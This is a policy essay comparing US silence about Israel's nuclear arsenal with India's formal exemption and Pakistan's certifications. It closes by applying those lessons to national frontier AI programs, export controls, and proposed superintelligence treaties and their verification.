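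Critics can also extend the complaint to almost any act of enforcement. In *Who can(not) have a nuclear weapon*, Swain accuses Western governments of having "tolerated, financed and concealed" Israel's arsenal while condemning Iran's ambitions. After the 2026 review conference, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, demanded "equal accountability — not nuclear exceptionalism," according to Mehr News Agency's *NPT review conf. failed due to Western 'excessive demands'*. India's critics can at least argue about whether India kept its promises. Israel has long promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, but the promise does not define "introduce," so critics have no agreed standard for judging when their grievance has been resolved.

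But repeated complaints do not necessarily mean that the harm is growing. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. That issue was the proposed Middle East zone only in 2015, and Goodman concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Gharibabadi was also defending a government accused of breaking its own safeguards obligations. Most importantly, ending the silence would not remove Israel's weapons or American protection of them, which are what the critics mainly object to.

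### Harm to two different norms

A third position is that the two arrangements cannot be ranked, because they damaged different things and no common scale exists for comparing them. The exemption for India weakened the expectation that exporters will not sell nuclear goods to a state with an uninspected weapons program, while the silence about Israel weakened the expectation that the same demands apply to friends and enemies.

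Israel's experience supports the distinction, because the silence gave it no access to nuclear trade. Citing foreign press reports, Cohen wrote that Israeli technical experts discreetly asked the United States and NSG members in 2006–2008 about a possible change in Israel's status, and that the answers amounted to "Now is not the time."

However, the exemption for India also violated the principle of equal treatment. Cohen asked why India should get an exemption and Israel should not, and he thought neither the United States nor the other suppliers had a principled answer. Their real reason, he wrote, was that India was a future great power on China's border. In 2006, critics quoted in The Forward's *In Plane Sight* expected the India deal to provoke complaints of double standards that would bring unwelcome attention to Israel. Shahid (2026), writing for a Pakistani think tank, cites Israel's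 arsenal and Canada's recent deal with India together as evidence of double standards. If governments combine the two exceptions in this way, some of the harm comes from both arrangements together and cannot be divided between them.

### The case that neither mattered much

Many of the treaty's supporters worry more about the five recognized nuclear powers than about the holdouts. In the Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association blames the "inaction, inattention, and intransigence" of the major powers for weakening the treaty. Rebecca Johnson of the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, accuses the United States and Russia of undermining or ignoring their disarmament commitments. Deepti Choubey heard the same complaint when she interviewed officials from sixteen non-nuclear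 states in 2008, and she recommended, among other things, that they demand more disarmament from nuclear-armed states other than the United States.

Security guarantees may better explain who built the bomb. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020), from a research center in Vienna, lists eleven countries that observers in the 1960s thought could build nuclear weapons within ten years. Five were American allies (Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany), Sweden and Switzerland were armed neutrals, and India, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan faced acute regional conflicts. Only India and Israel built lasting arsenals. Perkovich writes that superpower guarantees against nuclear threats helped persuade Australia, Germany, Italy and Japan to sign the treaty. The reliability of the American guarantee mattered far more to Japan and West Germany than what Washington said about Dimona.

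Sweden and Switzerland do not fit this account well, because they gave up the nuclear option without an alliance. Disarmament disputes do not explain everything either. In 2015 the Non-Aligned states were ready to accept a weak disarmament section, and the conference failed over the Middle East. An exception may also do harm by reinforcing a larger grievance. Officials who already believe that the nuclear powers ignore their own promises will see an exception for a friendly state as further evidence. Disarmament and security guarantees are probably the larger influences, but the exceptions may still have had an effect.

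### Could India have been tolerated in silence?

Imagining each country on the other's route helps separate the effect of each route from the circumstances in which the United States used it. The United States could hardly have stayed silent about India after May 1998, because India had announced its tests and no president could plausibly have avoided the finding that triggers sanctions under the Glenn amendment. Pakistan tested in the same month, so silence could not have prevented the reaction that officials would have feared most. Carnegie and Carson concede that publicity has no meaningful effect when states already assume that violations are common, and silence about India would have had just as little to protect.

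The United States could still have stopped raising India's weapons with its government and left the export rules alone. That would have kept the full-scope rule intact, but it would not have let India buy power reactors. A government can tolerate another country's warheads by saying nothing, but it can't sell a reactor that way, because the sale requires licenses, contracts and inspectors. Exporters would have had to break their own guidelines in secret to supply India, and getting caught would probably have done more damage than the open exemption did.

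India's first nuclear test suggests another way that silence can do harm. *The Smiling Buddha effect*, a study named after the code name of the 1974 test, examines why Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified the NPT within two years of it. It finds that the test spurred on the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada, whose governments toughened their policies and pressed the states that had not yet ratified. If Washington and Ottawa had agreed to treat the test as an unimportant peaceful experiment, they would have had much less reason to press anyone, and Kissinger might never have called the nuclear suppliers together.

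### What if Israel had received an open exemption in 1969?

An open exemption for Israel would have been odd in 1969 because the NPT was not yet in force, Israel had not signed it, and exporters had no full-scope safeguards rule to waive. The United States could only have published a statement that it accepted Israel's weapons and would not ask Israel to join the treaty, and publishing it at that time would have been dangerous.

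When the Senate approved the treaty in March 1969, 87 countries had signed it. American ratification would bring the number that had ratified to only eleven, according to Time's *The Nonproliferation Treaty*. To take effect, the treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other countries, so it would still be 32 short. A telephone transcript published by Burr and Cohen shows that William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had already asked in February where Israel stood on the treaty.

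West Germany was the critical case. It had refused to sign the treaty in July 1968 and still had not signed when Nixon met Meir. The Soviet Union would not ratify until West Germany signed, and the United States wanted the two superpowers to ratify together, according to *西ドイツの核不拡散条約（NPT）署名問題と米国の対応、1968-1969年* ("West Germany's NPT signature and the American response, 1968–1969"). If the United States had publicly accepted Israel's bomb, German opponents of the treaty could have asked why their larger and more exposed country should accept less. If they had delayed the signature, the Soviet Union could have withheld its ratification, and the treaty could not have come into force without it, however many smaller states joined. Nixon was still hoping for enough ratifications in November, when he issued his *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification of the Treaty*.

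The White House also feared that publicity would bring a Soviet nuclear guarantee for the Arab states. In his July memorandum, quoted by Ynetnews, Kissinger warned that this might "increase the danger of our involvement." The Nixon Foundation, which has an interest in defending the decision, calls Soviet assurances almost certain, but it is guessing about a reaction that nobody observed.

An open exemption for Israel in 1969 would probably have done more harm than the silence did. The United States and Canada could rally other governments after India's 1974 test because they disapproved of it, but the United States could hardly have led a protest against an exemption it had just endorsed. This does not fully justify the silence, because Nixon could also have tried the pressure that his officials recommended.

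Even in 2008, when the treaty was secure, an open exemption for Israel would have been riskier than India's. In *Why India and not Israel?* (2008), the Indian journalist Varadarajan answers Cohen's question with three differences. Israel had no comparable need for nuclear energy, it had allegedly helped apartheid South Africa with nuclear weapons, and its neighbors would react to an exemption. No country could credibly cite India's exemption as a reason to leave the NPT, he argued, but at least half a dozen states in Israel's region would start "making noises about quitting" if Israel got the same. He offered this as a bet, and Mubarak's retreat in 1995 suggests that such threats can be bluffs. Still, an open exemption would have given Egypt and its neighbors a specific decision to react to, which tacit tolerance had never done.

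### Why two cases cannot settle the matter

Each arrangement would probably have worked worse for the other country. The United States chose its route according to the circumstances. It stayed silent about Israel's weapons, which were hidden, when the treaty was young, and it publicly exempted India, whose weapons were already known and which wanted to trade. The comparison is harder because those circumstances, rather than the route itself, could explain any difference in the harm that followed.

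The cases differ in at least four ways besides the route. Israel's neighbors included hostile states without nuclear weapons that might have built them, while India's main rivals, China and Pakistan, were already armed. The silence about Israel began before the treaty was in force, and Carnegie and Carson note that norms may be most fragile when they are new, whereas India's exemption came when the treaty was almost universal. India tested openly and Israel did not. India's exemption also opened civil nuclear trade, which gave exporters a commercial motive to accept it that they never had with Israel. With only two cases, any of these differences could explain the result just as well as the choice between silence and a published exemption.

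The two routes are also harder to compare because the silence has lasted 57 years and the exemption only 18. The silence has had more time to cause harm and to be blamed for harm it did not cause.

Pakistan, the remaining holdout, is a somewhat useful comparison because it is in the same region as India and tested nuclear weapons in the same month, but never received an exemption. Its arsenal still grew, which suggests that India's could also have grown without the deal. But this comparison is also imperfect, because Pakistan's former chief nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold nuclear technology abroad, and China supplied Pakistan with reactors.

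### How the ranking depends on the weights

The scores below are illustrative judgments of the harm in each row, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). They exclude any benefits gained in return. The silence is scored twice, once alone and once together with American protection of Israel's program, because its critics usually combine the two.

| | Silence alone | Silence with American protection | Exemption |
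|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rules | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Suppliers' conduct | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Third states' weapons decisions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Treaty diplomacy | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Credibility of enforcers | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adding the rows under different weights gives these totals:

| Weighting | Silence alone | Silence with American protection | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rows count equally | 2 | 6 | 7 |
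| Suppliers' conduct counts double | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Text of the rules left out | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Treaty diplomacy and credibility count double | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| Third states' weapons decisions count triple | 2 | 8 | 9 |

The ranking depends more on what one blames on Israel's silence than on how one weights the rows. The silence alone did less damage than the exemption under every weighting. If American protection counts as part of the Israeli arrangement, someone who cares mainly about treaty meetings and accusations of hypocrisy will rank that arrangement as worse, while someone who cares mainly about export controls will still rank the exemption as worse.

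That result depends on the accuracy of the scores. The silence alone gets 0 for third states' weapons decisions because nobody has traced such a decision to it, but the records of most governments that considered a bomb remain closed. If those records showed that the silence had led even one government to build weapons, a score of 3 would be reasonable. With that row counting triple, the silence alone would total 11 against the exemption's 9.

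## Can tacit tolerance be turned into a formal exemption?

A government can turn tacit tolerance into a formal exemption, but none has done so for an undeclared arsenal, and any that did could hardly go back to saying nothing about it. The nearest precedent is Pakistan, whose nuclear program the United States tolerated between 1985 and 1990 through a statement that the president had to sign every year.

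### The yearly certificate for Pakistan

In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment, after intelligence reports that the country was building a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, according to The Friday Times' *The nuclear gospel according to Larry Pressler*. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States then needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Washington suspended the sanctions two years after the cutoff, according to Miller and Scheinman's *Israel, India, and Pakistan*.

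Congress added a new condition in 1985 with the Pressler Amendment, which President Reagan signed on 8 August. Pakistan could receive aid and military equipment in a given year only if the president certified to Congress that year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Senator Larry Pressler quotes the text in a book published by Penguin India. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* describes the first certification as factual and the second as a judgment, and argues that the amendment favored continued aid.

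Under the Pressler Amendment, aid to Pakistan stopped unless the president made a finding, whereas aid to Israel continues unless he makes one under the older amendments. In the last finding on Pakistan, the *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* of 5 October 1989, President George H. W. Bush (1989) made both claims in a single sentence and ordered the State Department to publish it.

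Reagan certified on 27 October 1986 that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, although intelligence reports described dramatic progress toward one, according to *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a press clipping in a CIA file. The certification depended on the word "possess," much as Israel's promise depended on "introduce." An official cautioned that it did not imply "any U.S. approval of the Pakistani nuclear program."

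By July 1987 Kenneth Adelman, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, believed that Pakistan had violated an American "red line" on enrichment. He warned that "presidential credibility" would suffer further unless the United States cut off aid, according to document summaries in the Digital Archive. Secretary of State George Shultz nevertheless recommended certifying again. On 17 December Reagan told Congress he had concluded that Pakistan had no device (Reagan 1987, *Letter, President Reagan to Speaker of the House, Enclosing Presidential Determination*).

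The certificate was meant to keep Congress informed, but it gave officials a reason to avoid learning too much. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that Reagan's officials feared they could not issue it if Pakistan told them the truth about its nuclear activities. Senior officials obscured those activities so that aid could continue.

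Bush stopped certifying in October 1990, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The cutoff blocked delivery of 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered, and Pakistan still did not have them when Pressler discussed them in the Senate nearly five years later, according to the Congressional Record (1995).

Miller and Scheinman note that the cutoff came after the Soviet Union had left Afghanistan, when the United States needed Pakistan less. The timing doesn't fully explain the cutoff, because the last Soviet troops left in February 1989 and Bush certified once more that October. The state of Pakistan's program mattered too. The American official Reginald Bartholomew told Pakistan that the president could not possibly certify while Pakistan held nuclear cores, the explosive centers of the weapons, according to a summary of British diplomatic papers, *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023). Pakistan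 had acted on two other American conditions but said that domestic politics prevented it from destroying the cores. It also objected that the law was discriminatory, which was fair, since the law applied to Pakistan and not to India.

The certificates made American tolerance of Pakistan stricter than the unspoken tolerance of Israel, because they came with a stated limit, a yearly deadline and an automatic penalty. But they depended on denying that Pakistan had the bomb, whereas a president who exempts a country from a nonproliferation rule has to admit that the rule would otherwise apply.

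### Attempts to get India's deal

Pakistan and Israel both wanted similar treatment when the United States promised to change the rules for India. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Burns ruled it out in July 2007, saying the United States would not "suggest a similar deal with any other country in the world," according to the Arms Control Association.

That March, Israel had already circulated a "nonpaper," a document that a government can disown, in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), according to Krishnaswami's *Israel playing spoilsport to Indo-US nuclear deal?* (2007). The paper listed a dozen criteria for deciding which states outside the NPT could buy nuclear technology. A senior Israeli official denied that Israel was seeking a waiver and said it wanted states outside the treaty to be able to acquire less sensitive technology for safe atomic energy (Ynetnews, *Dimona nuclear research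 center*).

The Arms Control Association, which opposed the India deal, thought Israel's list made India look bad. In *Israel’s Nuclear Trade Proposal in the Context of the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal* (2007), it pointed to the criterion that buyers must have complied with all their earlier nuclear cooperation agreements, which it believed India had failed to do in 1974. It also noted that Israel had not proposed that buyers ratify the test ban treaty or stop making fissile material for weapons. Israel had signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it.

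General criteria also suited Israel's policy of nuclear opacity better than a waiver would have. If the NSG had exempted Israel by name from full-scope safeguards, people would have asked what Israel was keeping from the inspectors. Under general criteria, Israel could have applied as one of several states outside the NPT.

After the NSG exempted India in 2008, Israel kept lobbying for objective criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and Multilateral Nuclear Approaches in the Middle East*. An Israeli source quoted in the association's *Israel States Strong Interest in Nuclear Energy* called the India-only exemption "myopic" and proposed the principle that "the harder you try, the more you qualify for." But it is unclear how much Israel wanted a new status. In his 2008 article on India's exemption, Cohen complained that Israel did not know what it wanted and had no leader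 with a plan.

Pakistan also asked for common criteria. It came closest to getting them in December 2016, when the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi circulated nine draft criteria for admitting states outside the NPT to the NSG. According to Arms Control Today's *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (2017), applicants would have to separate civilian from military sites, accept inspections at the civilian ones and promise not to test nuclear weapons. A new member could not block another applicant from outside the treaty, so India, if admitted first, could not have vetoed Pakistan.

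Pakistan said it had not seen the document, but a spokesman called the reported terms "clearly discriminatory" because they seemed to restate India's 2008 exemption. He had a point. In Dawn's *Formula for new NSG members leaves Pakistan out*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association explained that Pakistan would have to meet the same membership criteria as India and then win a separate exemption before it could buy anything.

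Before the India deal, Avner Cohen and Thomas Graham had proposed a separate agreement under which India, Israel and Pakistan would support nonproliferation from outside the treaty (*An NPT for Non-Members*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2004). It would have required Israel to acknowledge its nuclear status. That June, according to Dawn's *US mustn't pressure Pakistan, India*, the Carnegie Endowment suggested a looser arrangement in which the three states would make a political commitment to the nonproliferation obligations of the five recognized nuclear powers. Carnegie noted that Israel could make one such commitment without admitting to any weapons, by promising to do what the other named states did. A holdout can therefore take on public duties while staying silent about its arsenal, but it is hard to see how anyone could verify limits on weapons that officially do not exist.

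### One country or general criteria?

General criteria would answer the complaint that the United States changes the rules for its friends. They would also give the other holdouts a reason to behave better, which India's exemption did not. But the criteria are hard to choose. The table applies three that critics of the India deal have demanded or implied.

| Possible criterion | India | Israel | Pakistan |
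|---|---|---|---|
| Has ratified the test ban treaty | No, has not signed | No, has only signed | No, has not signed |
| Has stopped making material for weapons | No | Unknown, but the Dimona reactor still runs | No |
| Has not helped others get nuclear weapons | Yes, by most accounts | Disputed, because of alleged help to South Africa | No, because of A. Q. Khan's sales |

None of the three countries clearly passes. Criteria strict enough to reassure the treaty's members would probably exclude every holdout, and the exporters would have to drop the first two criteria to admit even India. Every government also benefits from criteria it already meets, as Israel's own list showed.

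General criteria might also reward states for leaving the NPT. If the criteria covered any state outside the treaty, a member could withdraw, build weapons and apply for an exemption. The drafters could prevent this by limiting eligibility to states that never joined, but then only India, Israel and Pakistan would have any use for the criteria, and the rule would in effect exempt them by name. An explicitly named exemption would be more transparent and would do less to encourage other states to leave.

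### The challenge of 2026

The American silence about Israel's nuclear capability came under unusual pressure in Congress after the United States and Israel together went to war against Iran on 28 February 2026. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 25 March, Representative Joaquin Castro asked Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, what nuclear capability Israel had. DiNanno said he could not answer.

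On 4 May Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (Rostampour, 2026) called the letter a rare congressional challenge to the policy. *Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons*, a newsletter by the nonproliferation analyst Joe Cirincione, includes the full text.

The members asked eleven questions and set a deadline of 18 May. Some were about the arsenal, including its warheads, launchers and plutonium. On the war, they asked whether Israel had told American officials its red lines for nuclear use, whether it had given assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons, and whether the administration had planned for further Iranian strikes on Dimona. They also asked what restrictions had kept DiNanno from answering, who had issued them and whom they bound, and urged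 Rubio to rescind the restrictions.

They argued that the United States acknowledged every other country's nuclear weapons and could not make sensible policy on Iran or Saudi Arabia while ignoring Israel's. They also anticipated the objection that disclosure might trigger nonproliferation laws. They noted that Congress had passed the Hyde Act for India and that presidents had issued waivers for Pakistan. If the same problem arose for Israel, they were ready to deal with it "through legislative action," an offer to help turn tacit tolerance into something closer to a formal exemption.

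Rubio testified to the same committee on 3 June. Asked whether Israel had nuclear weapons, he said, "I think most of the world assesses that they do," but added that Israel had never acknowledged them publicly, Aydogan (2026) reported. He called this "a feature of our foreign policy" and suggested that members could get a "more fulsome answer" in a classified setting. Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report, described his answer as perhaps the frankest public assessment by any American diplomat. But Rubio was careful to describe what the world believed, without giving the American government's own view or making any finding.

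The dispute continued into November. The State Department told CNN that it does not comment publicly on "specific platforms and postures," and referred Castro to the Israeli government. Castro told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that this was nonsense because he wanted an answer from his own government, according to Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* (2026) ("A first in the US"). He was still asking for the classified information and promised to use the majority's powers in the next Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, according to Magid's *12 Democrats push for nixing initiative mandating US boost to security ties* (2026). Committees could then hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which might get members a secret briefing but would not make the president say anything in public. The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) reported that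 official policy had not changed by 25 November.

### What conversion would take

An American president could acknowledge Israel's weapons without asking Israel, but an arrangement like India's would need Israel's agreement, because India made promises in return. Miller and Scheinman find it hard to imagine a significant change without a new nuclear understanding between the two governments. Some Israelis favor more openness. A June 2026 article from the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, urged a prompt shift to "selective nuclear disclosure" to strengthen deterrence against Iran. That would mean revealing enough to frighten enemies, which is very different from accepting inspections.

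The president would next have to decide what to acknowledge, since questions about the weapons' origins or a possible test could trigger the aid laws. Egypt Independent reports that American officials found in the mid-1960s that a uranium plant in Pennsylvania was missing hundreds of pounds of weapons-grade uranium, and that some intelligence officials argued it had gone to Israel.

Congress would therefore do well to pass a waiver before the president spoke, so that a later finding about an import or a test did not stop aid. It could write the waiver to cover any finding the president might make, without stating that Israel had weapons. The Hyde Act would be a poor model because it waived restrictions on nuclear trade. The Pakistan waivers the members cited are closer because they dealt with sanctions. A waiver may also become less urgent. In early November President Trump said that the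 United States might end its nearly $4 billion a year in military aid to Israel because "they no longer need it." If that aid ended, Israel would have less to lose from sanctions, though they could still affect arms sales.

If Israel also wanted nuclear trade, Congress would have to approve a cooperation agreement, and all 48 members of the NSG would have to accept an exemption. Turkey, a member and a harsh critic of Israel, could block the exemption alone.

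Israel would gain little from a formal exemption. The Dimona reactor is aging, but an exemption on India's terms would cover only peaceful, inspected facilities, so Israel could not use it to get a new source of plutonium for weapons. The exemption would help Israel build nuclear power stations, for which it chose a site at Shivta in the Negev in the 1970s. But Israel has managed without them since, and it could avoid the inspections, the published commitments and the fight in Vienna by leaving things as they are.

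### What it would risk

Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that an Israeli announcement might increase the pressure on other countries in the region to build their own weapons. Leaders in the region already assume Israel has the bomb, but an exemption would give their publics a new grievance while Saudi Arabia is seeking American nuclear technology. The United States would also find it harder to argue against new arsenals just after formally accepting one.

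A reader of Cirincione's newsletter raised the less-discussed risk that far-right ministers might feel free to make open nuclear threats if Israel declared its arsenal. When an Israeli politician talks about using nuclear weapons now, official spokespeople usually disown the remark because it breaks the policy of opacity. After a declaration, the government could still restrain its ministers, but it would lose the simplest reason for doing so.

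Disclosure might also do some good. Miller and Scheinman summarize an argument by McGeorge Bundy, William Crowe and Sidney Drell that Israel cannot reassure its neighbors about weapons it does not admit to having. The opposing view is that ambiguity may make the weapons easier to give up, since no declared nuclear-weapon state has ever disarmed. South Africa, for example, dismantled its bombs before revealing them. But Israel has shown no sign of wanting to disarm, so this benefit of ambiguity is mostly theoretical.

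These risks are a reason to separate acknowledgement from exemption. The United States could answer Castro's questions about red lines and Dimona in a classified briefing. That would address the most urgent problem, fighting a war beside a nuclear-armed partner without knowing when it might use the weapons. The briefing would not require Israel to declare anything or exporters to change their rules.

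### Could an exemption be turned back into silence?

Governments can repeal a formal exemption, but they cannot undo the public acknowledgment that came with it. If Congress withdrew the waivers for India and exporters stopped selling to it, India's weapons and the American decision to accept them would still be public knowledge. If a later president refused to discuss the subject, other governments would treat the refusal as a change in tone and keep relying on what earlier presidents had said.

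When President George H. W. Bush stopped certifying in 1990 that Pakistan had no bomb, everyone could infer that the United States believed it had one. His successors could not restore aid by returning to the earlier denial. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests brought more sanctions, and the United States openly lifted the sanctions when it wanted Pakistan's help after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

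The silence survived Ehud Olmert's slip in 2006, and has so far survived Rubio's answer, because neither remark became official policy. A signed finding or a statute, by contrast, commits the government. Companies also sign contracts for reactors and fuel that depend on a published exemption, which gives them a stake in keeping it.

A president can break the silence about Israel's nuclear weapons later but cannot restore it. That favors waiting when the effects of disclosure are uncertain. This argument is weaker in wartime, when members of Congress need to know what a partner might do, and it fails if someone else is about to end the silence, for instance through an Israeli test or an open threat.

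## What rules bind national AI programs, and can a program stay hidden?

No law or treaty in force in December 2026 bans states from building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments therefore have no general rule from which to exempt a favored country, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted India. They could still agree to say nothing about one another's programs, but how much they could conceal this way depends on what outsiders can detect. A large AI training site is hard to hide, but its purpose and the abilities of the systems it produces are much easier to keep secret.

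### The rules in force

American export controls come closest to a rule on national programs, because most frontier AI runs on chips built with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required licenses to export the most advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also adds the United Arab Emirates, except for some preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power from data centers in third countries.

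These controls restrict only what a government can buy, so a government without a license can still train AI on chips it already owns or makes itself. BIS decides on licenses for data centers case by case, and *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, notes that data centers in allied countries can still use American chips. The United States has even licensed some sales to China, the main target of the controls. The controls are also less demanding than the NSG's full-scope safeguards rule, because they do not open a buyer's home-built equipment to inspection.

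The new rule gives Israel no special treatment. As Holland & Knight point out, Israeli companies that design advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorized" designers, so manufacturers need a license to ship their chips unless BIS has already approved the company.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them (Article 2). Even for civilian models, it imposes duties rather than a ban. The heaviest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run.

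President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term his administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence." The accord places no limits on governments, but the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. These commitments are not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although the text leaves open the possibility of making them law. The accord also sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

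The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue the same month. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. On the eve of Trump's November visit to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. After Trump met Xi Jinping, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. It rests on an official's account, as the Nixon–Meir understanding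 does. The agreement concerns how armies use AI rather than who may build it.

None of these measures is a general ban on national frontier AI programs, and such a ban looks unlikely soon. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Some members of Congress disagree, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to VOA.

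### A treaty against superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have drafted the kind of rule that is missing in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They believe building it with current methods could well lead to human extinction, and they want to postpone building it, possibly for decades.

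Because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the draft limits the size of training runs instead:

- Runs above 10^24 operations are illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

The upper limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Owners would have to use a declared and monitored facility for any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

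An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could order inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, but only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own facilities. To partly offset this, the draft has each country run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the agreement's technical staff collect.

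States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. They could do the same to a member that cheated. Scher and colleagues explain this severity by comparison with the nuclear holdouts. They think the world could survive a few failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but not one failure to stop superintelligence. The draft cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack that has occurred, and many governments would deny that it covers a strike on a country that had neither signed the agreement nor attacked anyone.

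The draft makes exceptions for activities rather than for named countries. For example, the technical staff could allow larger training runs for medicine or self-driving cars. Military and intelligence data centers might also get less intrusive checks, which Scher and colleagues admit could make the agreement look unfair. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

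### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on threats instead of a treaty. They argue that if a state came close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of its AI, its rivals would disable the project first because either outcome would endanger them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start by spying, then covertly sabotage a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers or threaten other targets.

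MAIM would deter "destabilizing" projects and leave ordinary AI services alone, but no text defines the boundary between them. Rival states would make that judgment and enforce it, so a state could expect an attack on its project if any capable rival thought it too dangerous. The proposal therefore has no members or outsiders in the treaty sense, though it does exclude terrorist groups and "small pariah states," which the major powers would keep from getting AI chips. A country such as India or Israel falls between the superpowers and the pariahs, and its program would be safe as long as no rival able to attack it felt threatened.

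Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers. They show that states have motives and means for sabotage, but not that leaders expect it and hold back because of it. The covert methods they favor also make poor warnings. They point out that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which gives a saboteur cover, but a government that blames a software bug has not been deterred. They do recommend that states spell out the steps of escalation to one another.

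The two proposals disagree most about verification. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause because each side would suspect the other of secret work, whereas Scher and colleagues think keeping track of chips could settle those suspicions. But a state planning to sabotage a project also has to find it first.

### What outsiders could detect

Scher and colleagues rated the methods foreign governments could use to find groups of AI chips. The table gives their ratings for three group sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

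| | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10^24 operations | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| Records of chip sales | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| Electricity use | Very useful | Not useful | Not useful |
| Interviews and spies | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

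These are judgments by supporters of an agreement, not results from trials, and some assume cooperation. A foreign government can photograph a site without permission, but it needs access to see full sales records. Malaysia is already moving toward collecting some of this information. Its trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

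The table also shows that about 1,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's upper limit in under two weeks without drawing enough power to stand out. But the same chips would need more than three years for a training run of 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2025.

### A 100-megawatt site

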